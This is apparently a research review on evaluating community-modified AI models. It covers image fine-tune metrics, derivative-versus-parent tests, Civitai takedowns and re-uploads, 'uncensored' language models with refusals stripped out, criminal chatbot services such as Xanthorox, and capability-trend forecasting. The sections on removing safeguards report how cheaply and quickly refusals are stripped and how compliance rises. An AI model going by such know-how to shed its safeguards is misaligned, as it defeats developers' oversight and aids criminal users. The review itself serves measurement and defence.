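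Votes from different years are hard to compare because standards change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows this problem with research ideas. In a second round of ratings, people scored new AI-written ideas 0.29 points higher than those in the first round. But the score of an unchanged human-written idea rose 0.44 points over the same period, so the AI ideas had not improved relative to it. For pictures, an evaluator can include the same set of old pictures in every round of voting and measure later models against it. This makes results comparable across rounds, but the evaluator has to pay people for each one.

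#### Automatic scores for prompt match

Software can check thousands of pictures for the price of a small human vote. GenEval, a common test, uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. It was useful when models often failed, but its own errors now matter more than the models' errors. *EPIC* (2026) presents a method for controlling image models and reports that GenEval marked 227 of the method's pictures as wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct.

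Newer tests use a model that can read images to check whether a picture meets each requirement in the prompt. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), individual people agreed with the human consensus on 94.8 per cent of judgments, while the judgments of Google's Gemini differed from it 168 times. If all of those came from the 1,200 judgments in the comparison, Gemini's agreement was 86 per cent. Over half of the differences involved how several things combine or relate to each other, an area where image models also still have room to improve. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of other automatic judges failing on counting and on prompts that say what to leave out.

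Preference scores come from models trained to predict which pictures people will like, and makers can raise these scores without improving their pictures. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 increased one such score, HPS v2, from 31.45 to 32.60 for a picture of an astronaut on a horse, although the picture got worse. The study also examined eight methods that change how guidance works. It calculated how much of each method's effect amounted to stronger guidance, then compared the method with ordinary guidance at that strength. All eight won less often in this comparison than in the usual one. One of them was a decoy the researchers had made by deleting random words from the prompt, and it had also scored well in the usual comparison.

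To compare a derivative model fairly with its parent, evaluators need to test both at several guidance scales. If the derivative beats the parent only when the parent runs at a low scale, the derivative may only be reproducing the effect of a higher scale.

#### Realism and likeness

The usual score for realism is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A program converts a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones into lists of features, then compares the averages and the spread. For a single feature with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the distance is

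$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

Two sets with means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 have a distance of 5, and identical sets have a distance of 0. FID does not take the prompt into account, so a model that draws excellent cats when asked for dogs can get a good score if the real set contains enough cats.

Measuring the distance between generated images and a set of reference pictures can show large gains on a narrow target. In *ORAL* (2025), adapters for Stable Diffusion 2.1 cut the distance to a set of cartoons from 110.22 to 25.77, and to a set of retro pictures from 145.23 to 41.50. Researchers made those adapters and had reference pictures for every style. Community makers rarely share their training pictures, as *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) points out, so an evaluator has to decide what the maker was aiming for and assemble a reference set.

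Likeness scores have the same difficulty. A program converts a generated picture and a reference photograph into vectors and measures how closely their directions match. An adapter that can only reproduce its training photographs would get an excellent score, so testers should prompt for new settings and poses. The subjects should be objects or consenting volunteers. If the subjects, training pictures and scoring program stayed the same every year, likeness scores could track progress in the training methods that people share, without anyone testing the existing models of real people.

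#### Time, cost and official counts

Speed is easier to measure. Some adapters reduce the number of steps needed to make a picture, and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats these as a separate type from style and subject adapters. If one picture takes $t$ seconds and a share $p$ of pictures is good enough to keep, the average time for a usable one is $t/p$. A model that takes 20 seconds per picture and succeeds 60 per cent of the time needs about 33 seconds on average per usable picture. A version that takes 2 seconds and succeeds 40 per cent of the time needs 5.

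A faster model may also draw different things. *DefaultShift* (2026) examines how accelerated models fill in details that the prompt leaves open, such as an object's colour. These details drifted away from the original model's, and naming the colour in the prompt greatly reduced the drift. Time per usable picture can still be a good way to track progress if the graphics card, the prompts and the standard for "usable" stay the same, but variety needs a separate check.

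Annual official counts are useful for following reported harm, but they cannot show how much community models contributed or whether those models became more capable. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children about people trying to generate child sexual abuse material. An online service can report the requests it sees, but a model on someone's own computer sends no reports. The total can also rise because more companies look for such requests.

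#### Noise and changing judges

Random seeds affect scores more than many comparisons allow for. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, chance moves a model's score by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Four pictures per prompt reduce these errors to about 0.6 and 1.2. The difference between two versions of FLUX.2-klein then has a standard error of about 1.7 points if their errors are independent, so even a 3-point gain is uncertain.

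Evaluators who use an automatic score should save the pictures as well as the results. When a better judge replaces the old one, they can use it to rescore the whole archive, so that a change of judge doesn't look like a change in the models. This makes prompt match the most practical measure of general ability to track over time, with a small blind vote each year to check that the judge's scores still agree with people's judgments.

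### Derivatives against their parents

The nearest thing to a large comparison of community image models with their parents comes from a study of harmful uses. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 models on eight sites whose descriptions advertised things that hosting sites restrict, from sexual images to copyrighted characters. They tested 170 of these and 18 base models on 34 prompts from a safety benchmark. An image-reading model scored each picture from 1 to 5:

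| Models and prompts | Prompt match | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 2.82 | 3.73 |
| Derivatives, all prompts | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Derivatives, all prompts, with trigger words | 2.66 | 4.00 |
| Derivatives, prompts on their own subject | 3.06 | 3.88 |
| Derivatives, prompts on their own subject, with trigger words | 3.01 | 4.04 |

Trigger words are terms that a model's maker links to a new subject or style during training, so that using them in a prompt calls it up. They made the pictures look better but match unrelated prompts less well, so including or omitting them can reverse the result.

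Across all prompts, the derivatives scored about 0.1 points higher than the base models on both measures. Wang and colleagues compared group averages, which can differ even if no derivative improved on its base model. Suppose two base models score 3.2 and 2.4, an average of 2.8. If three-quarters of the derivatives descend from the better one and every derivative scores the same as its parent, the derivatives average 3.0. The derivatives' larger lead on their own subjects may also reflect easier subjects, because the base models' figure appears to cover all 34 prompts.

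Wagner and Cetinic made a more closely matched comparison but did not score the models. They gave the ten most popular complete models on Civitai the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", and did the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, from which most of the ten descend, using the same seeds and settings. The base models already depicted women and men differently, and the difference was greater in the popular derivatives, which mostly showed women nude and often showed men in professional clothes. Retraining had clearly changed what the models drew by default, but two one-word prompts cannot show whether the models had become better at following instructions.

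No controlled measurement of uplift appears to exist for a representative sample of community image models. The practical obstacles are modest. An evaluator could draw 100 adapters at random and test each one on 20 prompts about its own subject and 20 about other subjects, with four seeds per prompt. The parent model would get the same prompts and seeds. Each adapter would require 320 pictures, including the parent's, so testing all 100 would take about 44 hours on a graphics card that takes five seconds per picture.

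Prompt wording needs more care than it does with text models. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that many trigger words on Civitai are not English words, so the parent model needs an ordinary description instead. Makers also use programs to caption their training pictures. Of the about 11,000 popular models whose captions Wagner and Cetinic could examine, over 70 per cent had captions in the style of an anime image board, with short tags separated by commas. A benchmark written in full sentences could understate these models' capabilities. Each model should get every prompt in both forms, and the evaluator should use practice prompts to choose the better form before the test begins.

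It can also be hard to tell what an adapter is for. In a census of 63,288 image adapters, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) found that about 21 per cent contained a detailed training record. For the rest, the evaluator has to rely on the maker's description and example pictures.

Measurement of video models is further behind. Wang and colleagues excluded models made only for video, and there appears to be no controlled comparison of community video fine-tunes with their parent models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms associated with abuse, but the terms included ordinary words such as "realistic", and the search did not test the models' capabilities.

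Image scores cannot substitute for video scores. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, and a judge that scores each frame separately would give full marks to a clip in which nothing moves. A video test needs separate scores for whether the requested movement happens, whether people and objects stay the same throughout, and whether the picture flickers. It also has to fix the length and resolution, since a derivative model that makes shorter clips will seem faster.

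### How bans and re-uploads broke the record

The datasets behind both 2025 studies end around the start of that year, shortly before Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned models of real people in May, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the rival site Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, also because of pressure from payment companies.

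Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. This figure is plausible given the earlier counts, since the 34,439 models tagged by December 2024 would have grown to about 46,000 by May at the December rate. Records downloaded from the site today therefore show hardly any such models, even for years when the community made thousands.

Many of the files survived elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. Uploaders had given the copies names such as "Test model". Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 models of real people among the Hugging Face files they labelled in 2024. Repeating their name search would miss most of the new copies and could suggest that little had changed.

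Upload dates also became unreliable. Wang and colleagues found their largest monthly spike in April 2025, when 62 per cent of the month's models were on an archive site. Of those, 79 per cent were existing models that had arrived from Civitai on 24 April and been given a new date. New uploads to Civitai of the kinds in the study barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. A chart of the combined total would therefore show a surge in new models that did not happen.

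Wang and colleagues count copies on different sites separately, and about 41 per cent of their 23,947 models were mirrored, so the number of distinct models must be smaller. Downloads are also hard to add up. The archive's entries averaged about 23,000 downloads and Civitai's about 1,500, but the archive mainly links to files on other sites, so its figures may include downloads those sites had already counted.

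Estimates of how many archived models have been deleted from their original site differ widely. Wang and colleagues found that 12 per cent of the archive's models in their study had disappeared. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of the archived models shared in one forum community had been deleted at least once, but people have more reason to share an archive link when the original no longer works. Neither percentage applies to community image models in general.

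It is also unclear how much activity the bans moved elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues found that forum posts mentioning models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that people may have moved there after Civitai's ban. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so these posts can't be compared with the level before it.

An evaluator can still use the records up to early 2025 as one series. A later series should begin with a new count of distinct files across several sites, with each file dated by when it was first seen. The evaluator should join the two series only if they can apply the later method to a snapshot from before April 2025. To measure capability, it is better to choose a sample of lawful style and object adapters now, keep the files and their parent models, and test them with the same prompts and seeds each time a new generation appears.

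## Measuring models with safeguards removed and models sold to criminals

Many people who alter language models want a model that answers requests the original refused, rather than one that scores higher on tests. Hobbyists call the result an "uncensored" model. Removing refusals raises the compliance rate but does not necessarily add knowledge or skill. If a model could not write working malicious software before the change, it will now attempt the task but usually still fail.

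*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under 200 dollars. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that an automated tool can now remove them in minutes. Some of the demand for these models is legitimate, and NPR's examples include cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

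### Compliance and competence

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests. If its compliance rate is $c$ and its competence $q$ is the share of its answers that are correct and complete enough to use, the number of useful harmful answers is $100cq$:

| | 30% of answers usable | 60% of answers usable |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers 20 requests | 6 | 12 |
| Model answers 80 requests | 24 | 48 |

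Testing only compliance or only ability can hide differences in how much help a model gives. The two models in the bottom row comply equally often, but one is twice as much help. The two in the right-hand column are equally able, but one gives four times as many useful answers.

Removing refusals from the more capable model raises its total from 12 to 48, and the whole rise comes from compliance. Sometimes both things change at once, for instance when someone compares an uncensored version of a new model with an older model that still refuses. The total then goes from 6 to 48. If the refusals go first, compliance adds 18 and competence adds 24. If the skill comes first, competence adds 6 and compliance adds 36. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a fair split averages them, which gives 27 for compliance and 15 for competence. If $H = cq$ is the amount of useful help per request,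 the general formula is

$$H_2 - H_1 = (c_2 - c_1)\,\frac{q_1 + q_2}{2} + (q_2 - q_1)\,\frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}$$

The first term is the part due to compliance and the second the part due to competence.

Measuring $q$ for the parent is difficult because the parent answers few harmful requests, and those are probably the mildest. Its success rate on them is therefore not comparable with the derivative's on the full set. A better method is to test both models on harmless tasks that need the same skills and that neither model refuses, such as repairing ordinary software or answering chemistry exam questions. This also avoids producing anything dangerous, though a harmless task is never a perfect substitute.

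The same distinction applies to safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse questions on a dangerous topic or leave the topic out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes evidence that the second approach protects open-weight models more robustly. Removing refusals does not give a model knowledge it never had. Someone would have to add that knowledge through further training, which would be a real gain in competence.

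### Tests of uncensored models

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and had found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025. The study then put 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0 per cent. (Some later work quotes 74.1 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper.)

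The 61-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. But it is a difference between two groups, and most of the 20 modified models were not made from any of the five unmodified ones. One of those five, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39 per cent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent.

Size made no consistent difference to compliance. A model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of several much larger ones, and a copy compressed to 5 bits came second. But larger models generally contain more knowledge, so a small uncensored model may comply as often as a large one and still be much less useful.

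Sokhansanj concludes that makers can get models to comply with requests without making them less capable. The evidence is that only 0.6 per cent of the modified models' answers were errors and 2.6 per cent were nonsense. However, a fluent answer can still be wrong, and the study did not test the models' ability.

The list of prompts also affects the result. Some of the 50 are requests for help with fraud or violence, while others conflict only with one country's rules, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence. Compliance with the second kind is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

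Compliance rates also depend on the scoring rule. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that 84 uncensored models complied with an average of 69.3 per cent of 55 harmful prompts, compared with 23.1 per cent for 22 models with safeguards. It counted any answer without one of 227 common refusal phrases as compliant, even if the answer was nonsense. Sokhansanj, who reported an average of 80.0 per cent for uncensored models, counted nonsense as a failure to comply. Because the scoring rules differ, the two averages for uncensored models don't show a trend.

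The more useful result in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* compares derivatives with their parents, using 12 derivatives for each way of making them:

| How the makers produced the derivative | Parents' compliance | Derivatives' compliance | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20.6% | 77.6% | +57.0 |
| Direct removal of refusals | 12.5% | 68.0% | +55.5 |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% | +3.4 |
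| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% | −3.8 |

Models that had mostly refused requests mostly complied after training or direct removal of safeguards. Merged and compressed models behaved much like their parent models, and the small differences could be due to chance.

Both studies used language models as judges, whose verdicts need checking against human ones. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand for whether the model had complied. GPT-5's verdicts matched those labels 99.7 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B's only 68.3 per cent. An evaluator who used the weaker judge could have reported a very different compliance rate from the same answers.

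### Counting uncensored models

A search by name misses models whose makers don't advertise that they removed the safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found such models through their relations to others. It built a network of models and datasets, linking each derivative model to its parents and the data it was trained on. It labelled 1,218 models with safeguards, 1,218 without, and 171 datasets. A program then learned to classify each unlabelled model or dataset from its own description and those of its neighbours. For example, the page of one Mistral fine-tune doesn't mention safeguards, but it lists an uncensored parent and a dataset of toxic answers, so the model is very likely uncensored too.

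The program correctly classified about 98.9 per cent of the models whose labels the researchers had hidden from it, compared with 74.2 per cent for a keyword search. They then applied it to 17,104 models, gathered mostly by searching for related terms, and it marked 11,598 as uncensored. They tested 84 of these and found that all were uncensored.

That total should be read with caution because the study's definition covers any model without proper safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that had no safeguards to remove. The ten most downloaded models, most of which are ordinary releases, account for about 47 per cent of all downloads in the study. The study also dates the first 36 uncensored models to 2 March 2022, the date that Hugging Face gave to every older model.

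The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says only that there are numerous such models, but several counts now exist:

| Source | Data up to | Entries | Repackaged copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | At least 4,609 include GGUF files |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 with one label | Not separated |

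The third row comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which found 3,471 original models and an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each. The remaining 547 entries were merges. These figures are less certain than their precision suggests, because GPT-5 sorted the entries in a single pass and nobody checked the results by hand.

Repackaging a model makes it harder to remove, though it doesn't make the model more compliant or more capable. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. One of these accounts, which had 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, so a later census would have missed those copies.

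It is less clear how many people use the copies. Sokhansanj reports that quantized models had only 10.1 per cent of downloads. But a single account in the same study had 21.5 per cent of downloads, and 10a Labs says that account specialises in quantized copies. Many quantized models probably lacked the tags the study relied on.

The number of uncensored models is growing quickly, but this growth is not evidence that the models are becoming more capable. NPR reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models by May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. If each original had 2.4 copies, the 6,000 would include about 1,800 separate models. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool produced roughly 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period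 after the tool appeared, output by other methods also rose, from about 89 to about 155 a month.

It also does not show how many people use uncensored models for crime. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use these models, and GPT-5 classed 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious. *Consiglieres* reviewed 229 such applications by hand a year earlier and judged 14 of them, or 6 per cent, to be designed for malicious services. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that it classed as "not safe for work", including one that imitated Hitler. The definitions and dates differ, so the true share could be near either figure.

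### Effects on ordinary ability

If removing refusals damaged a model, the gain in compliance would come with a loss of competence. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a direct check, with 1,000 MMLU questions for each of six models:

| Model | With refusals | Refusals removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | +0.7 |
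| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 72.6 | −2.1 |

The average change is −0.1 points. If the two versions of a model disagree on 5 per cent of the questions, the standard error of each change is about 0.7 points, so only the loss in Qwen3-32B is large relative to the error. That model scored 74.8 after a random change of the same kind, which suggests that the loss came specifically from removing refusals. But the test allowed only a four-token answer, so it could not detect damage to longer tasks, such as writing a program.

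*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) measured compliance and competence in the same model. Courts need faithful translations and summaries of violent or sexual evidence, but a model with safeguards may refuse or tone down the text. Removing refusals raised success on harmful requests from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent and reduced the share of summaries that toned down the evidence from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and following instructions moved by at most one point, and translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, so almost all of the increase in harmful help came from compliance.

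The one large loss was 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A model that answers more requests but is less truthful may give users more wrong instructions, so evaluators should not assume that a stable MMLU score means stable competence on harmful requests.

Other side effects don't appear in accuracy scores. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares a Gemma model and a Qwen model with uncensored versions of both from the same maker. The models had to make economic decisions that gave them nothing to refuse, and the originals made all 10,800 of theirs without a refusal. The uncensored versions still decided differently from the originals. The Gemma version became less confident and the Qwen version more confident, although the maker had altered both in the same way. Neither uncensored version showed any economic skill.

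For most models, the best estimate of an uncensored version's knowledge is its parent's score, give or take a point or two. This doesn't hold if the makers also trained the model on new material, merged it with another or compressed it heavily, so those versions need their own tests.

### Paid criminal services

Security companies regularly report new AI services for criminals. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes one that Trellix found on sale, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, which Sophos found on a hacking forum. The evidence usually points to something more ordinary than the specially built models that the names and advertisements suggest.

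*Consiglieres* cites an earlier study, partly by the same people, that examined 212 malicious services and identified only eight underlying models. The paper's own search of underground forums found 32 relevant listings. Twenty of them promoted services, including WormGPT, which was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, a small, old model that anyone can download. The other 12 were mostly guides to building a free substitute, such as DarkGPT.

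Russian reporting from December 2026 describes the same practice. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) quotes experts who say buyers of supposed hacking models are overpaying for ordinary, safe ones. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts the usual subscription at $20 to $50.

The most detailed public test of such a service is by three researchers at the security company Trend Micro. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, examined a chatbot that cost 300 dollars a month and compared it with its seller's claims:

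| Seller's claim or feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs on the seller's own servers | Ran at least partly on Google's Gemini |
| Custom models trained on the latest data | Did not know of fairly recent software vulnerabilities |
| Option to search the internet | Returned an error |
| Writes code without restrictions | Produced clear, effective code for two malicious requests |

The extra training seemed only to remove the model's limits and give it a flirtatious personality. In the terms of the earlier table, the seller had added compliance to a model whose competence came from Google.

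Part of the evidence for this was the chatbot's statement that it was based on Gemini. This is weak evidence because models often misidentify themselves, but Google confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the service combined several commercial AI products with open-source programs, and that Google disabled the accounts it found. It also describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid model at the account holder's expense.

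Misleading sellers are common outside criminal markets too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 grey-market services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developers do not offer them. Of 24 models tested from three of these services, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Researchers had used the 17 services in 187 academic papers, so evaluators should check where their access comes from.

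None of these studies shows what proportion of criminal services resell public models, stolen access or anything else. *Consiglieres* provides the closest figures. It found 188 web applications advertising uncensored text and identified the models behind 65 of them. At least 52 of the 65 used a freely downloadable uncensored model. The share of all 188 would be 28 per cent if none of the other 123 did, and 93 per cent if all of them did. Most of the 52 were role-play sites from public directories, so this range does not describe criminal forums.

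### The limits of watching closed markets

*Consiglieres* searched the forums for the names of models the researchers already knew, so it would have missed sellers who kept their model's name secret, as they have good reason to do. Muah.AI, a paid role-play service, renamed two free community models, and the researchers identified them only from users' discussions on Discord.

Each observer sees a different part of the market. Google can detect criminals who use Gemini but not those who run a downloaded model on their own computers. It concludes that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on commercial ones. That may be right, but Google's data would make commercial models look more important than they are. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, although Trend Micro's finding on Xanthorox made the threat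 look smaller.

Services change quickly. Four of the 17 grey-market resellers had closed by the time the audit appeared, and a seller can switch to a different model overnight without telling anyone. A test result therefore needs a date, because a second test a month later may in effect test a different product.

The best approach is often to identify the model behind a criminal service and test that model instead. If the service's answers match those of a public model on many prompts, the evaluator can download that model and measure its compliance and competence under controlled conditions without paying the seller. The service itself then needs testing only for what the seller may have added, such as tools or access to stolen data.

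### Legal and ethical rules

Buying access to a criminal service gives money to a criminal, and may break the law if the seller is on a government sanctions list. If the service runs on stolen API keys, every test question also adds to a victim's bill. An evaluator needs legal advice and a written spending limit before the first purchase, and should not buy anything a public copy could replace.

University researchers also need to consult an ethics board. The board for *Consiglieres in the Shadow* classed the study as not involving human subjects because it dealt with models and listings. The researchers followed the Menlo Report, whose principles for computer security research cover respect for the people affected, the balance of benefit and harm, fairness, and respect for the law. They proposed no new way to remove safeguards and reported their findings to six hosting sites.

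Disclosure during a test can affect the measurement. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit, because a warning could have led them to change or withdraw their products. They did inform the developers whose models were involved, and Sancho and colleagues sent their findings on Xanthorox to Google. Researchers usually finish the test, then tell whoever can stop the abuse, then publish.

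Testers should also decide in advance what they will not ask for. Sancho and colleagues did not try to generate phishing sites, because the seller threatened to close the account of anyone who did. Many countries criminalize creating or possessing sexual images of children, and some laws also cover text, usually with no general exemption for research. Evaluators should leave out prompts for such material unless the authorities have cleared the work. For other topics, a compliance test can often stop after the first few sentences, which show whether the model is answering without giving a useful answer. A model may start to answer and then refuse, so a small sample of tests should run to the end on an isolated machine.

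Researchers agree less about publishing the answers. Sokhansanj put the full set online so that others could check the scoring, and *Consiglieres* describes plans to release a collection of harmful answers as a benchmark. Checking matters because the judges disagreed so much, but complete answers could help someone cause harm. A reasonable compromise is to publish the prompts, labels and scores, and share the answers only with researchers who agree to keep them private.

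## Estimating the trend and forecasting from it

A test result shows what one model could do on one date, so a forecaster needs comparable results from several dates. The forecaster also has to separate gains made by the community from gains made by laboratories, because one new base model can raise the scores of all its derivatives.

### Base models and community uplift

The best community score at date $t$ is

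$$S_t = B_t + U_t$$

Here $B_t$ is the score of the developer's model from which the best derivative descends, and $U_t$ is the total that other people added to that score. If the best derivative is three generations removed from the developer's model, $U_t$ is the sum of three uplifts.

Suppose the best community score rises from 64 to 76 in a year, and the two best derivatives come from different base models:

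| | Base model | Uplift | Best community score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 58 | 6 | 64 |
| Second year | 69 | 7 | 76 |
| Change | +11 | +1 | +12 |

The laboratory that trained the newer base model supplied 11 of the 12 points. The 1-point rise in uplift probably understates the community's progress, because people have had less time to work with the newer model and it may leave less room for improvement. Testing recent derivatives of the old base model gives a better measure. If the best of them now scores 67, the community gained 3 points in a year from the same base model.

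Sometimes uplift accounts for most of the rise. In scores collected by Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a selection of graduate-level science questions, in September 2024. By February 2025 researchers at Stanford and other institutions had retrained it to make s1.1-32B, which scored 63.6. Eleven weeks later Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, which scored 66.8 as published. The scores come from different testers, so the differences are rough, but they show how quickly the next base model can match a large uplift.

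### The capability boundary

Zhang and colleagues estimate the capability boundary for each amount of training compute in four steps:

1. Collect test scores for about 7,000 models, and estimate the compute used to train each one's base model. All derivatives of one base model get the same compute figure.
2. Plot each model's score against the base-10 logarithm of compute, $z$.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of the models fall below.
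4. Fit the curve on one period, then count how many models from the next period exceed it.

The curve is

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}}$$

The score starts near $y_0$ at low compute and levels off at $y_0 + L$. $\beta$, which cannot be negative, sets how steeply the score rises, and $a$ shifts the rise left or right.

The curve is fitted to the 98th percentile of model scores, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle. The penalty is 0.98 for each point by which a model's score lies above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it lies below. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the total penalty as long as more than 2 per cent of the models are above it.

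These are the boundaries at $10^{24}$ operations, fitted to all periods together:

| Test | Boundary score |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 70.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.3 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 53.9 |
| Long stories (MuSR) | 53.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.4 |

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations for Llama 2 70B and about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ for Qwen2.5-14B. The boundary scores are percentages of correct answers, without the leaderboard's adjustment for guessing.

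#### Stability over time

To test for change over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into those released by June 2024 and those released in each of the next three quarters. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models scoring below the previous period's curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98 per cent. Maths scores kept rising past the curve, and instruction-following scores did so to a lesser extent.

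A margin of 2 percentage points is fairly loose, because it allows 4 per cent of new models to score above the curve, twice the intended share. If scores at a given amount of compute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 1.5-point rise in the boundary would produce that result. The boundary could rise that much every quarter, or 6 points a year, and still pass each time.

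The method also shows where uplift is most likely. Before any further training, base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on maths and following instructions. Forecasters should therefore expect most community gains in skills like these and much smaller ones in knowledge.

#### Fixed compute and fixed size

Memory is usually the hobbyist's main limit, and it restricts a model's size more than its training compute. Progress at a fixed size has been much faster than progress at fixed training compute. Using a separate statistical model of size and time, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data, and from 3 to 94 per cent on maths.

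The rise in MMLU-Pro scores is compatible with an unchanged relationship between training compute and score, because developers now train small models for much longer. Qwen2.5-14B took about ten times as much compute to train as Llama 2 13B, a model of almost the same size released 14 months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Hobbyists' models can therefore keep improving even if nobody finds a better way to use compute.

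Pooling periods sets the maths boundary too low because the pooled data include older, weaker models. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about $10^{24}$ operations, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. The pooled boundary at that compute is 53.9, far below the latest estimate of 94 for that size. For any skill that is still improving, a forecaster should use only the latest period's curve.

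### A year of later work on old base models

Zhang and colleagues also tested models released in the year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. They divided these into derivatives of base models already on the leaderboard, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and models from new families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They compared both groups with the curve for the leaderboard's last three months.

This comes closer than any other published comparison to isolating the effect of later post-training, which is all training after the expensive first round. The base model's compute was already fixed for the old families, so a rise above the curve would have to come from later changes, unless it came from luck or leaked questions. On five of the six tests, the old curve still lay above the best scores. On the maths test, the boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of a general rise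 among smaller models.

A year of further work on old base models therefore seems to have done little to raise the top scores on those five tests. But the comparison cannot show how much hobbyists achieved, because it mixes their models with those of laboratories and companies. It also compares each model with a curve instead of with its parent model, so a derivative could score 10 points higher than a weak parent and still fall below the curve.

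The sample could also have missed strong but little-known fine-tunes, because most of the models were chosen by likes. Of the 1,346 models with a listed base family, at least 642 have about four billion parameters or fewer, and only 97 belong to named families with more than 14 billion. The evidence is thinnest at the high-compute end, where the maths boundary moved.

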